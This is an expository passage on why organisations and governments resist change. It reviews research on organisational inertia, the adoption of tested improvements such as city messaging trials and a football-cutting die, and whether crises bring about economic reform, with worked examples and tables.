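March generalised this point in 1991. He used "exploitation" for improving and using what an organisation already knows, and "exploration" for trying things with unpredictable results. Exploitation produces benefits sooner and more reliably, and those benefits go to people close to those who did the work. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore tend to exploit more and explore less, which can ruin it in the long run.

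He illustrated a related problem with a computer simulation. Each member of an imaginary organisation held some true beliefs and some false ones. The organisation also had official beliefs, which it updated by learning from members whose beliefs were more accurate, while members learned the official beliefs. If members learned quickly, everyone soon agreed, and the organisation could learn nothing more from them, even though some of the shared beliefs were false. The official beliefs ended up more accurate if members learned slowly, or if a moderate number of newcomers kept arriving with different beliefs.

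A simulation shows that training new staff thoroughly in the approved method has a disadvantage, because the newcomers most likely to notice a better method may learn the old one before they can suggest it. We can't learn from a simulation how often this happens in real organisations.

### Structural inertia

These explanations concern what happens inside an organisation. Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that whole populations of organisations would become resistant to change even if no manager were biased or afraid. They reasoned as follows:

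- Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do.
- To be reliable and accountable, an organisation must do things in much the same way from day to day.
- The stable routines that make this possible also make the organisation hard to change.
- Organisations that resist change are therefore more likely to survive.

They were mainly thinking of an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, form of authority, basic technology and the kind of customers it serves. Changing the core is dangerous because people must learn new roles and earn the trust of outsiders again, much as in a new organisation. A university could move its offices without much risk, but would risk far more by replacing its lectures with apprenticeships.

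Selection can make a population more rigid even if none of its members changes. Suppose a population starts with 50 flexible firms and 50 rigid ones, and each year 10% of the flexible firms and 5% of the rigid firms fail. After ten years, about 17 flexible firms and 30 rigid ones remain, so the rigid share has risen from 50% to 63%. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) derived a general version of this result in *The evolution of inertia*, showing that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population that no new organisations enter. The effect is stronger when organisations are intricate or when people inside them find it hard to see how the parts fit together.

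One change can also lead to others. A company that reorganises its sales department may have to change how it bills customers, which may require new software. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, proved within their theory that the chance of failure increases the longer a reorganisation takes. This is a mathematical result, so it depends on the theory's assumptions. Even if those are correct, the organisations that survive may not be the most useful ones. A rigid hospital, for example, may outlast a flexible one while giving its patients worse care.

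### Does changing the core really kill organisations?

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the theory with records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers covering almost two centuries. They reported in 1993 that newspapers were more likely to fail just after a major change, such as a change in content, and that this danger was greater for older newspapers. The danger then declined with time, as Hannan and Freeman had predicted.

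Heather Haveman reached a different conclusion in her 1992 study of savings and loan associations in California. The associations had mostly made home loans until the government let them enter other markets. Haveman found that some kinds of expansion improved their profits and chances of survival, especially when the new business was close to what they already knew. Barnett and Glenn Carroll reviewed the research in 1995 and found mixed results across many industries.

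Studies of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of a change from the reasons for making it. A newspaper that is losing readers is more likely both to change and to close, so change can look dangerous even if it helps. Change can also look safer than it is, because organisations with plenty of money may both find it easier to expand into new markets and be less likely to fail.

Barnett and Carroll helped explain the mixed results by distinguishing the disruption of changing from the value of the new arrangement. Consider a hypothetical firm with a 5% chance of failing each year. A reorganisation would raise this to 15% for two years and then lower it to 2%. The firm's chance of surviving five years would fall from 77% to 68%, but its chance of surviving 20 years would rise from 36% to 50%. A study that followed the firm for only a few years would make the change look like a mistake.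 A manager who planned to retire in five years might well refuse it, even if it was best for the firm.

Other researchers have questioned whether routines are as rigid as the theory implies. Martha Feldman spent four years observing the housing department of a large American university, where staff repeated tasks each year, such as moving students into their rooms. In 2000, she reported that staff kept altering these routines because solving one problem often created another or showed them something else they could improve. The changes didn't require a crisis or a reorganisation, but they were fairly small and affected work that the staff controlled themselves.

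For larger changes, Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly recommended in 1996 that a company put the new activity in a separate unit, with its own staff and methods, while senior managers remain responsible for both. The new unit does not have to follow routines designed for the old business, and the old business can remain reliable. In 2004 they reported on 35 attempts to launch major innovations. More than 90% of those organised this way reached their goals, compared with a quarter or fewer of the rest. But the companies chose how to organise each attempt, and those that set up a separate unit may have had better ideas or more committed leaders. Without randomised experiments, it is hard to know how much of the difference the structure caused.

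## What happens when organisations are given a tested improvement?

A manager who turns down a new method may simply doubt that it works. Researchers can remove much of that doubt by testing the method inside the organisation and showing managers the result. They can return later to see whether anyone still uses it.

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities ran between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses psychology to improve government services. Together they wrote letters, emails and text messages asking people, for example, to pay an overdue fine or turn up for a police entrance exam. Some residents, chosen at random, got the new message, while others got the city's usual message, a plainer one or nothing.

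The cities faced few obstacles to using what they learned. The changes were cheap, city staff had helped write them, and any legal or political objections had come up before the trial began. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

Over the year from March 2021, the researchers asked the departments what they had done since the trials. In 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%, the city had used a tested version again. This was close to the 32% that researchers, officials and others had predicted on average.

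The forecasters were less accurate about what would affect adoption. They expected cities to adopt the messages that worked and drop the rest, but cities adopted 25% of the messages that had no benefit or did harm, 25% of those with a benefit small enough to be chance, and 30% of those with a statistically clear benefit. Cities adopted messages with larger effects somewhat more often (38% in the top third, 17% in the bottom third), but that difference could be chance. So could the difference between cities where someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department (33%) and those where everyone who had worked on it had left (19%).

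The best predictor of adoption, by far, was whether the city had already been sending a message of that kind. Cities adopted the new version in 14 of 21 cases (67%) when the trial only changed the wording or design of an existing message, but in only 6 of 52 cases (12%) when the message itself was new. That gap was 55 percentage points, while forecasters had expected 11.

The strength of the evidence did make a difference where a message already existed. The following counts can be worked out from the percentages that DellaVigna and colleagues report:

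| | Adopted when the benefit was clear | Adopted when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent such a message | 9 of 10 | 5 of 11 |
| Message was new | 1 of 23 | 5 of 29 |

Cities used nearly every proven improvement to a letter they were already sending, but they dropped nearly all the new letters that had proven effective. Two of the new letters had raised the response rate by more than 20 percentage points.

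### Why cities dropped messages that worked

DellaVigna and colleagues considered several explanations. The first was money, since a city already budgets for a letter it sends every year but may have no funds for a new one. If printing and postage were the obstacle, the gap should have been much smaller for emails and texts, which cost almost nothing to send, but it was nearly the same.

The gap was just as large between trials in the same city, so differences between cities cannot explain it. Differences between departments are harder to rule out. Departments that already wrote to residents might also have had more staff or better systems, and they tended to put more forms online. Overall, though, the departments in the trials put about as many forms online as their counterparts in similar cities.

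DellaVigna and colleagues think officials probably had more faith in the new messages from the start, rather than less. Setting up a new mailing takes more work than rewording an old one, and a city would be unlikely to do that work unless it expected a good result.

They conclude that the main cause was organisational inertia. A city has to decide whether to send a message, and then what to put in it. Staff send a tax notice every year anyway, so using the better wording takes little extra effort. But when the trial of a new letter ends, sending it again is not part of anyone's routine. The records fit this account, because cities that dropped a new letter sent nothing in its place.

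Inertia in this sense describes what happened but doesn't explain it, so the researchers asked officials what would have helped. They got answers about 25 of the trials in which a city had not adopted a promising message, and from 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups gave the highest rating to having senior decision-makers treat the matter as a priority, and the lowest to stronger evidence and simple reminders. One official explained that if a manager does not expect employees to do this work, "it falls off their priority list". Officials may prefer to blame their superiors when their own department did nothing, but their answers suggest that few had forgotten the message or doubted the result.

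If every message with a positive effect had stayed in use, the outcomes the cities cared about would have risen by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The messages the cities adopted raised them by 0.89, about a third as much. For existing messages, cities achieved 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points, and for new ones only 0.32 of 2.48. These figures assume the messages would keep working as well as they did in the trials, and they leave out the staff time needed to keep a new mailing going, so some of the cities may have been right to stop. A few more people at a town meeting might not justify the work, but a letter that brings in thousands of dollars in unpaid fines probably would.

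All these improvements were small, so it is hard to apply the 27% to larger reforms. Rewording a letter threatens nobody's job and needs no vote, so it should be easier to adopt than most reforms. But it is also easy to ignore, because a busy department head loses little by doing so. A change worth a hundred times as much would get more attention from senior officials and probably meet more opposition.

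### Trials for show

In the blog post *Needed*, Hanson says he thinks organisations let academics run field trials mainly to associate with prestigious people, and that most have little interest in adopting what they test. Even a promising idea usually needs a lot of work to fit a particular organisation. This work is hard to publish, so academics have little reason to do it, and hardly anyone else will pay for it. Hanson is writing partly from frustration with his own field, prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. There has been money and prestige for theory, laboratory experiments and small trials of these markets, but very little for adapting them to a working organisation.

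The American cities fit Hanson's description of what happens better than his explanation for it. A city that wanted only the prestige of a trial would have had no reason to adopt nine out of ten proven changes to its existing letters. Prestige may have been a more common motive when the message was new. Directors or department chiefs took part in 62% of the trials of new messages, compared with 33% of the others, as we might expect if cities ran them for prestige. But senior officials may also have taken part simply because a new mailing needed their permission.

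A company has a stronger reason than a city to act on a profitable result. Cho and Rust (*The Flat Rental Puzzle*, 2010) studied a large car-rental company that charged the same price regardless of a car's age and sold its cars after about 2.7 years. Cars lose value fastest when they are new, so replacing them this often was expensive. Cho and Rust calculated that the company would make more money by keeping cars almost twice as long and renting out the older ones at a discount. Even on pessimistic assumptions, they expected profits to rise by 6% on a luxury model, 25% on a compact and 101% on a recreational vehicle.

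The company had once taken 20% off the price of older cars, but stopped because so many customers chose them. It had no records of whether revenue had risen or fallen. An executive remembered the experiment as a failure and doubted that another would teach the company anything, but agreed to try again at four rural branches from January to May 2007. Revenue from newer cars fell by 16% compared with the same months of 2006, while revenue from cars over two years old quadrupled. Total revenue rose by 12.4% at these branches and by 7.5% at six similar branches without the discount.

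With only ten branches, that difference could easily be due to chance, but the plan did not depend on higher revenue. Keeping a luxury car for five years would save the company about $4.70 a day in replacement costs, so it would make more money unless the car's rental revenue fell by more than 13%.

In a comparison of earlier research, DellaVigna and colleagues put adoption of the new pricing at zero. Cho and Rust had suggested that companies facing a complicated problem settle for a strategy that is good enough, often one copied from a successful rival. This company was earning about 50% a year on the cars Cho and Rust studied, so poor results weren't pushing its managers to look for something better. A more respectable reason for caution was their worry that renting out older cars would damage the company's reputation for quality, which a five-month trial was too short to settle. A longer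 trial would have been reasonable, but the worry was a weak reason to give up on the idea.

### When workers lose by the improvement

Football makers in the Pakistani city of Sialkot had a better cutting tool in their workshops but depended on employees who would lose money by using it. The city makes about 40% of the world's footballs. Workers cut the panels from sheets of artificial leather by pressing down on a metal die, like a pastry cutter. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014) invented a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet, which they describe in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. It lowers a firm's total costs by about 1%. Profits in the industry average 8% of sales, so this would raise a typical firm's profit by more than a tenth.

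In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 firms chosen at random, and expected most of them to start using it quickly. After 15 months, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. Yet one of the city's largest firms, which had not received a free die, had bought 32 dies on nine occasions, so the die evidently worked.

That firm also paid its workers a monthly salary and a bonus, while more than 90% of firms paid cutters for each piece they cut. The new die slows cutters down, at least while they are learning to use it. A cutter on piece rates who normally earns $150 a month would lose $30 if she worked 10% more slowly for two months. All the savings on leather would go to the owner, who in a typical firm would gain about $490 a month. When the researchers asked firms why they were not using the die, the most common answer was that the cutters were unwilling.

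The owner could easily have made up the cutter's $30, but first had to know that the die was worth having. Owners relied on their cutters for this, and some cutters misled them. In Atkin and colleagues' model, a cutter who knows more about the die than the owner may persuade the owner to reject it, even though it would raise profits. The owner could give the cutter a reason to tell the truth by promising extra pay if the die turned out well.

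In September 2013 the researchers tested this explanation with the 31 original firms still in business. At 15 of them, the researchers offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's pay, if the workers showed the owner within a month that they could use the die. They reminded the other 16 firms of the die's benefits and offered them another demonstration. Each group included 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Five of the 13 adopted it in the group where workers were offered payment, and none did in the other group.

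This result points to incentives rather than status-quo bias. The money went to the workers, so it should not have changed the minds of owners who were simply attached to the old die. The cutters were not mistaken to resist the new die either, since it would have reduced their pay. However, the researchers had also explained the conflict of interest to the owners in the first group, and owners who watched a successful demonstration could see that the die worked. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of better information.

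It also does not explain why the owners had not offered such a payment themselves. Atkin and colleagues suggest that it may not have occurred to them, or that changing how they paid people seemed too much trouble for a die they had doubts about. The old pay system may have persisted through inertia and so kept the old die in use. Eight of the 13 firms still did not adopt the new die after the offer, so there were probably other obstacles.

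### When managers do not know or do not believe

Some managers do not know about a better method, and others have heard of it but doubt that it would help them. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports on a trial that began in 2008 with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms averaged about 270 employees, which is large, but lacked many practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. For example, 93% of the plants that later received the full treatment recorded defects in their cloth, but none had a standard way to analyse the records and act on them.

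Consultants spent a month studying each plant in the trial and recommended improvements from a list of 38 practices. In plants chosen at random, they then stayed for four more months to help carry out the recommendations. These plants went from using 25% of the practices to 60%. The control plants, which received only the recommendations, went from 28% to 40%.

The plants that got help became about 17% more productive than the control plants. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the help raised each plant's profits by $325,000 a year, roughly doubling them.

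Many directors at first doubted that the changes would help. The consultants often had to start with the easiest ones in a single part of the factory, and went further once the directors had seen results. Atkin and colleagues note that the original report on the trial attributed the firms' failure to adopt these practices to a lack of information and to weak competition, which lets badly run firms survive.

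The directors of the control plants had a detailed report on their own factory and what to change, but they made only about a third as much progress as the other directors. Those directors' four extra months gave them proof from their own factory and skilled people to set up the new systems. The trial can't show which mattered more. More than a hundred other plants in the area made no changes on average between 2008 and 2011, so competitors were not copying the successful ones.

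When the researchers returned in 2017, nine years after the trial began, the plants that had received help were using 46% of the practices and the control plants 32%. The helped plants had lost 40% of their improvement, but use of the practices had fallen in the control plants too. After adjusting for how many practices each plant had used in 2008, the researchers estimated that the extra help still added about 20 percentage points, as it had in 2011. The researchers and consultants had expected a steeper decline. The firms had also introduced many of the practices in their other plants, which the consultants had not helped.

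In the plants that had received help, more than half of the lost practices disappeared because a new plant manager arrived. Others lapsed when directors became busy with other business, or when firms decided that the practice was not worthwhile. Written procedures on the wall and daily meetings about quality were among the first practices dropped. But of the plants that had started recording defects by type, clearing out old stock or servicing looms before they broke down, none had stopped. Inertia probably helped to preserve these practices once they became routine, much as it had preserved the older habits. With only 17 firms, the exact figures are uncertain.

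*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Brazil that tested the effect of information without any practical help. In 2016 the researchers randomly selected about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on studies of how much reminder letters to taxpayers increase tax payments. In Peru, for instance, a simple reminder had increased compliance by 10%, and one adding that most people pay on time had increased it by 20%.

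About 38% of the invited mayors attended. The researchers asked the towns 15 to 24 months later whether they sent reminders. Among towns whose mayors had not been invited, 32% did, and attending the session raised the figure by about 10 percentage points. If about 68% of the mayors who attended would otherwise not have sent reminders, roughly one in seven of that group changed policy because of a short talk. That is a large effect for so little effort, although the rest of the group still did not send reminders.

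Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the research findings may have persuaded the mayors. Some may have learned for the first time that such letters existed, and others may have been reminded that they wanted to collect more tax. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found signs that the session had been more persuasive in towns that already sent letters, as their American results would suggest. But a different model fitted the Brazilian data equally well.

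In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues offered to sell research findings on programmes for young children to 764 Brazilian officials, most of them mayors. The officials paid with tickets for a lottery to win a trip to the United States, and were willing to give up tickets worth about $36 on average. Most changed their expectations when they saw the findings, but about a quarter did not. This suggests that many officials are interested in evidence, although being curious about a study is much easier than setting up a programme.

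### Comparing adoption rates

DellaVigna and colleagues compare their 27% with figures from other studies. These include the ones already described, a 2019 study by Kremer and colleagues of 41 development projects funded by the US government, and a 2022 study by Wang and Yang of 633 policies that China first tried in some regions.

| Study | What counts as adoption | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and Rust | Branches that varied the rental price by the car's age | 0% |
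| Atkin and colleagues | Firms that made over 1,000 balls with the new die | 14% |
| Kremer and colleagues | Projects that grew to reach over a million people | 24% |
| DellaVigna and colleagues | Tested messages that cities used after the trial | 27% |
| Hjort and colleagues | Towns that sent tax reminders | 36% |
| Bloom and colleagues | Management practices in use nine years later | 46% |
| Wang and Yang | Policies that China extended nationwide | 54% |

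The rates measure such different things that their order means little. Two of them include organisations that would have used the method anyway. The 36% for Brazil appears to cover every town whose mayor was invited, but 32% of the other towns sent reminders too, so the invitation added only about four points. In India, the plants were already using 25% of the practices before the consultants arrived, so the 46% rate represents a lasting gain of about 21 points. The Chinese figure may be high because ministries chose where to try out their policies and local politicians made a special effort to help them succeed.

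We can learn more about causes from the trials that changed what people knew or what they stood to gain. In Brazil, information alone had some effect. In India, the control plants, which received only advice, improved by 12 points, while plants where consultants stayed to help improved by more than twice that. In Sialkot, another reminder of the die's benefits had no effect while cutters still stood to lose from its use. Poor information and poor incentives were also connected there, because owners were badly informed partly because of how they paid the people who advised them.

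The evidence for inertia is correlational. The gap in adoption between new and existing messages in American cities is the largest difference in any of these studies, but the departments that already sent letters were not chosen at random. Similarly, Kremer and colleagues found that projects using an existing distribution network were about three times as likely to grow large, although these projects may also have been cheaper to expand.

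None of the studies measured status-quo bias itself, because none included a comparison with people who had no existing method to keep. Researchers could, for instance, offer both dies to people who were setting up a football workshop and had not yet hired cutters. If nearly all of them chose the new die, we would know that owners of established firms were not rejecting it on its merits, but we would still have to separate the effect of the owners' attachment to the old die from the effect of their cutters' resistance.

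## Do stable conditions slow change, and do crises speed it up?

Many economists think that governments put off useful changes until something goes badly wrong. The "crisis hypothesis" is their name for the claim that economic or political crises make reforms more likely.

### Interest groups in stable countries

Mancur Olson had already explained why large groups struggle to organise. In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he added that even groups that can organise take time to do so and rarely disband afterwards. A country therefore accumulates more of these groups the longer it goes without a revolution, an invasion or a defeat in war.

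Most of these groups are small enough to gain from policies that harm everyone else. Suppose the members of a trade association earn 1% of the national income and want a rule that would bring them $10 million a year but cost the country $500 million. They would bear about 1% of that loss, or $5 million, and still be about $5 million better off. An organisation whose members earned a third of the national income would bear about $167 million of the loss, so it would have good reason to oppose the rule. Olson argued that as narrow groups accumulate, they win more such rules and resist attempts to remove them.

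He used this theory to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945, while Britain, which had kept its institutions through the war, grew slowly. Dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many German and Japanese interest groups. But both countries also had skilled workers and ruined factories to rebuild, so they might have grown quickly anyway.

Statistical tests of Olson's theory have given mixed results. Kwang Choi compared industrial democracies in 1983 and found slower growth in those that had been stable for longer. Virginia Gray and David Lowery tested the theory on American states in 1988 and found little support. When Jac Heckelman reviewed 25 years of tests in 2007, he judged that they favoured Olson on the whole, though with many exceptions. Many of these tests use a country's years of stability as an indirect measure of its interest groups, but long-stable countries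 also tend to be rich, which leaves them less room to grow by catching up with others. Slow growth also doesn't show that interest groups blocked any particular reform.

### Waiting for the other side to pay

Groups can also delay a reform they all want. Alesina and Drazen (1989), in *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, consider a government that covers part of a growing deficit by printing money, which causes inflation. Everyone agrees that taxes must rise, but each group wants another group to pay most of them. Alesina and Drazen call this standoff a "war of attrition", after a biological model in which two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

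Each group knows how much inflation hurts its own members but not how much it hurts the other side. At first, each can hope that its rival is suffering badly and will soon accept the larger share. That hope fades as the months pass, because a rival in real trouble would already have given in. A group stops waiting when:

chance that the rival gives in this month × gain from winning < cost of waiting another month

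Suppose the new taxes will cost $100 million, of which the side that gives in will pay $70 million and the other side $30 million. Winning is therefore worth $40 million. One group puts the chance of its rival giving in at 30% in the first month and lowers its estimate by two percentage points each month. If the rival holds out, this is when the group gives in:

| Monthly cost of waiting to each group | Chance needed to keep waiting | When the group gives in | Total cost of the delay to both groups |
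|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 5% | Month 14 | $52 million |
| $7 million | 17.5% | Month 8 | $98 million |
| $11 million | 27.5% | Month 3 | $44 million |

The severe crisis ends the dispute so quickly that the two groups lose less in total than they would have under mild inflation. The moderate crisis is the worst of the three, because it greatly increases their monthly losses without shortening the dispute enough to make up for them. Drazen and Grilli (1990), in *The Benefits of Crises for Economic Reforms*, present a formal model in which very high inflation can make a country better off by ending such a dispute sooner.

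The example leaves out that a rival under more pressure is also more likely to give in, which is a reason to hold out longer. Alesina and Drazen prove that in their model, higher costs still make the reform happen sooner on average.

Anything that makes inflation easier to live with should therefore delay reform. Countries with high inflation often raise wages automatically in line with prices ("indexation"). Drazen and Grilli find that indexation leaves people no better off on average, because it raises inflation and postpones reform. A more unequal split of the taxes also lengthens the delay, because there is more to gain by waiting. If the two groups had to share the taxes equally, neither would gain by waiting and they would agree at once.

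After the First World War, French, German and Italian politicians broadly agreed that deficits had to fall but fought over who should pay. That dispute, rather than the lack of a better plan, delayed action. Raymond Poincaré's successful French programme of 1926 was much like the one he had proposed in 1924. In France and Italy, the dispute ended when the right consolidated its power, and workers bore a disproportionate share of the burden.

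In Alesina and Drazen's model, every group wants the status quo to end, and none is biased towards it. They reject the idea that governments irrationally wait until things get bad, because it would mean that some countries are more irrational than others. That objection isn't decisive, since equally biased governments could face different circumstances. But in stable conditions, when waiting does almost no harm, even a faint hope that another group will pay can keep unbiased groups waiting for years.

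### Long quiet periods and sudden shifts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that a small circle of officials, legislators and businesses usually runs each area of policy and changes it only slightly. Occasionally an issue attracts wider attention. Critics then describe it in a new way and take it to courts, committees or agencies outside the circle, and policy may change more in a few years than it had in decades. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium", a term borrowed from evolutionary biology.

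One of their main examples is American nuclear power. In the 1950s, a single federal agency both promoted and regulated the industry, with the support of a congressional committee. Critics later raised doubts about safety and found allies in the courts, state governments and other committees. Rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity also put buyers off. Orders for new reactors collapsed in the mid-1970s, several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so the turning point came without a disaster.

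Jones and Baumgartner later found a similar pattern in government budgets, which contain more tiny changes and more huge ones than they would if governments adjusted smoothly to new needs. One possible reason is that governments ignore problems until they become large. If the need for a service grows by one unit a year and officials act only when the shortfall reaches ten, spending will stay flat for nine years and then jump by ten units. The jump may look like a response to a crisis even though conditions barely changed between the ninth year and the tenth.

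### Evidence that crises bring reform

Easterly and Drazen, in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* (2001), compared countries' inflation with their inflation five years later. Countries that started with extremely high inflation ended up with lower inflation than countries that started with moderately high inflation. The tendency of extreme figures to fall back towards the average would not usually be enough to take them below figures that started closer to it. The paper found the same pattern for the black-market premium, the extra amount people pay for foreign currency outside official channels, but not for shrinking economies, budget deficits or current account deficits (which arise mainly when a country imports more than it exports).

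They inferred reform from the later inflation figures rather than from what governments had done. Foreign aid may also explain part of the pattern, because countries in the most extreme situations received less of it. *Inflation's Children* (Bruno and Easterly, 1996) compared countries that could not pay their foreign debts. Those with high inflation reformed more and recovered better than those with low inflation, which had received more aid. Aid may have let the low-inflation countries put off reform, much as indexation would.

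*The Needle in the Haystack* (Duval, Furceri and Miethe, 2018) provides the best evidence from rich countries. It records when 26 advanced economies adopted major reforms of job protection, unemployment benefits, and industries such as electricity and telecommunications between 1970 and 2013. Researchers have proposed so many causes of reform that their results can depend on which ones they include in a statistical model, so the paper tests which causes still matter across many combinations.

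High unemployment, recession or an open economic crisis made reform more likely in every area studied. For example, when unemployment was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a major reform of job protection for permanent employees was about five percentage points higher. Such reforms were rare, so a country with the average chance of about 2.5% in a given year would then have a chance of about 7.5%. Reform would be three times as likely, but still improbable in that year.

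An earlier OECD study of 21 countries, *The Political Economy of Structural Reform*, also lists economic crises among the important influences on reform. Neither study can show that the crisis itself caused the reform. For instance, strict job protection may contribute to high unemployment, and it also leaves a country with more rules to relax. People also disagree about whether making it easier to dismiss workers is beneficial.

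### Evidence from 70 countries

In *Policies in Hard Times* (2021), Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues tested the crisis hypothesis with data from 70 rich and developing countries between 1973 and 2006. They counted 306 crises, which included bank failures, government defaults and inflation of at least 20% a year. They measured reform with seven indices, each running from 0 (heavy restrictions) to 1 (a free market).

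The table shows how far each index was above or below its expected level in the year a crisis began and the four years after it. The estimates account for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide trends. Figures in bold are too large to be easily explained by chance.

| Area of policy | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm exports | +0.012 | +0.005 | −0.014 |
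| Tariffs | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.012 |
| Payments for foreign trade | **−0.040** | −0.022 | **−0.072** |
| Electricity and telecommunications | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| Banking | **−0.036** | −0.019 | **−0.077** |
| Share and bond markets | −0.021 | −0.004 | **−0.064** |
| Investment across borders | **−0.050** | −0.028 | **−0.080** |

None of the figures is clearly positive, whereas most would be if crises promoted this kind of reform. In autocracies, the banking index fell by about 17% of its average level, while in democracies none of the changes was clearly different from zero. For cross-border investment in democracies, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.06 to a rise of less than 0.01, so a large positive effect is unlikely.

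Gokmen and colleagues think that crises push democracies towards reform but also make reform harder. After a crisis, democracies were about 12 percentage points more likely to be in a programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in difficulty and often asks for reforms in return. There were also some signs that their governments were weaker, and weaker governments find it harder to pass anything controversial.

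In autocracies, a crisis was followed by more demonstrations and less public support for private ownership. The yearly chance of becoming a democracy rose from about 2% to 4%. Gokmen and colleagues suggest that frightened rulers restored restrictions to please businesses that profited from them. This fits their finding that the autocracies that survived were the ones that reversed reforms. But some rulers may only have wanted to stop money from leaving the country, and temporary controls can be a sensible response to a financial panic.

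The autocracy results are also less certain than they appear in the table. When the researchers controlled for how liberal each country was before its crisis, the estimated fall in the cross-border investment index shrank from 0.080 to 0.021. Because 56% of all the yearly observations fell within five years of the start of a crisis, the study provides little evidence about what happens in a country that has been stable for decades.

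### Why the studies disagree

Mahmalat and Curran (2018) reviewed this research in an article also called *Do Crises Induce Reform?* Mahmalat's doctoral thesis, *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform* (2020), includes a version of the review that covers 19 studies and finds conflicting results even for some of the most studied kinds of crisis.

The studies define crises differently. Abiad and Mody counted inflation above 50% a year as a crisis and found no effect on financial reform. Agnello and colleagues used a threshold of 20%, took their reform data from the same source, and did find an effect. If more severe crises have more influence, we would expect the study with the higher threshold to find the effect, although the two studies also covered different countries and years. Easterly and Drazen found their result almost only in countries with inflation above 1,000%, so it is compatible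 with Gokmen and colleagues, who used a threshold of 20% and found nothing similar.

A fixed limit also doesn't account for what people are used to. Inflation of 25% would probably alarm voters used to 2%, but might relieve voters who had just lived through 200%. In a study of Latin America, Lora and Olivera had more success with a relative measure, the gap between a country's current income per person and its previous peak. A larger gap went with more reform in several areas, including trade and privatisation.

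Measuring reform is just as difficult. An index of market freedom does not register a new industrial policy or a better vaccination programme, even if a crisis brought it about. Researchers must also choose how long after a crisis to keep counting reforms. If they stop after two years, they will miss reforms that take longer to pass, but if they continue for ten, they may credit the crisis with unrelated ones.

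The crisis hypothesis can also become circular. Suppose a government does nothing when annual inflation is 60% but acts when it reaches 90%. A supporter of the hypothesis can say that 60% was not yet bad enough and that the real crisis came at 90%. No set of events could prove this version of the hypothesis wrong, which is why Dani Rodrik called the argument virtually non-falsifiable. Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance what counts as a crisis and including the crises that led to no change.

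Lists of successful reforms can mislead for a similar reason. Campos and Esfahani examined reforms of state-owned companies in 24 developing countries and found that an economic downturn had preceded about 80% of them. To tell whether downturns made reform more likely, we also need to know how often downturns occurred without a reform. In Gokmen and colleagues' data, more than half of all years fell in the aftermath of a crisis, so most reforms would follow a crisis even if crises had no effect.

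Finally, an economic crisis may bring down a government, and its successor may reform because it is new and popular. In a 1998 study, Aaron Tornell put the chance of trade reform at 27% after an economic crisis alone and 60% after one accompanied by drastic political change. Campos and colleagues likewise found that political crises did more than economic ones to bring about trade reform, and that economic crises often seemed to hinder reform. On this evidence, a change of government might bring much of the benefit without an economic collapse.

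### Reform in good times

Politicians have some reason to introduce difficult reforms while the economy is healthy, even though the reforms may seem less necessary then. Alesina and Furceri (2020) found that voters tended to punish governments for reforms made during a downturn and often rewarded them for reforms made during an expansion. Voters seemed to judge a reform by the state of the economy at the time, although its benefits usually take years to arrive.

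In a 2003 study of 123 countries, Pitlik and Wirth found the most economic liberalisation during deep slumps, less in periods without a crisis, and the least during moderate slumps. This pattern resembles the war of attrition with the three costs of waiting, in which the moderate crisis did the most damage. A moderate slump may use up the money and goodwill that a government needs for reform without frightening opponents of reform into giving way.

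Good times seem to suit some reforms better than others. In a study of 50 countries, Roberts and Saeed found that governments were, if anything, more likely to sell state-owned companies in prosperous periods, when they can presumably get a better price. By contrast, voters would have little reason to support emergency measures against extreme inflation if prices were stable.

### Organisations under threat

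The theory that managers look for improvements when results fall below target implies that trouble should make organisations more willing to change. In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton gave reasons to expect the reverse. They drew on research about individuals, groups and organisations to argue that people under threat consider less information, leave decisions to fewer people and fall back on what they know best. They called this "threat rigidity".

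Rigidity can be useful when the danger is familiar. A hospital that runs short of beds every winter may benefit from putting one person in charge and following last year's plan. But if the danger is new, last year's plan may be useless, and the staff who realise this may no longer have a say in the decision.

The two theories may apply to organisations in different degrees of trouble. A shipyard that misses its profit target but has $50 million in reserve can afford to risk $10 million on a new process. The same experiment could ruin a shipyard with only $12 million. In a 2006 study of Japanese shipbuilders, Pino Audia and Henrich Greve found that small firms became less likely to expand their factories when results fell below target, while large firms did not. This is roughly what we would expect, since small firms usually have less to fall back on.

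Threat can also make an organisation more willing to spend money on a change while making it cling more tightly to its usual way of working. Clark Gilbert studied how American newspapers responded to the internet and reported in 2005 that alarmed managers quickly found money for online editions, but also tightened their control and tended to reproduce the printed paper on a screen.

### Crises also bring harmful changes

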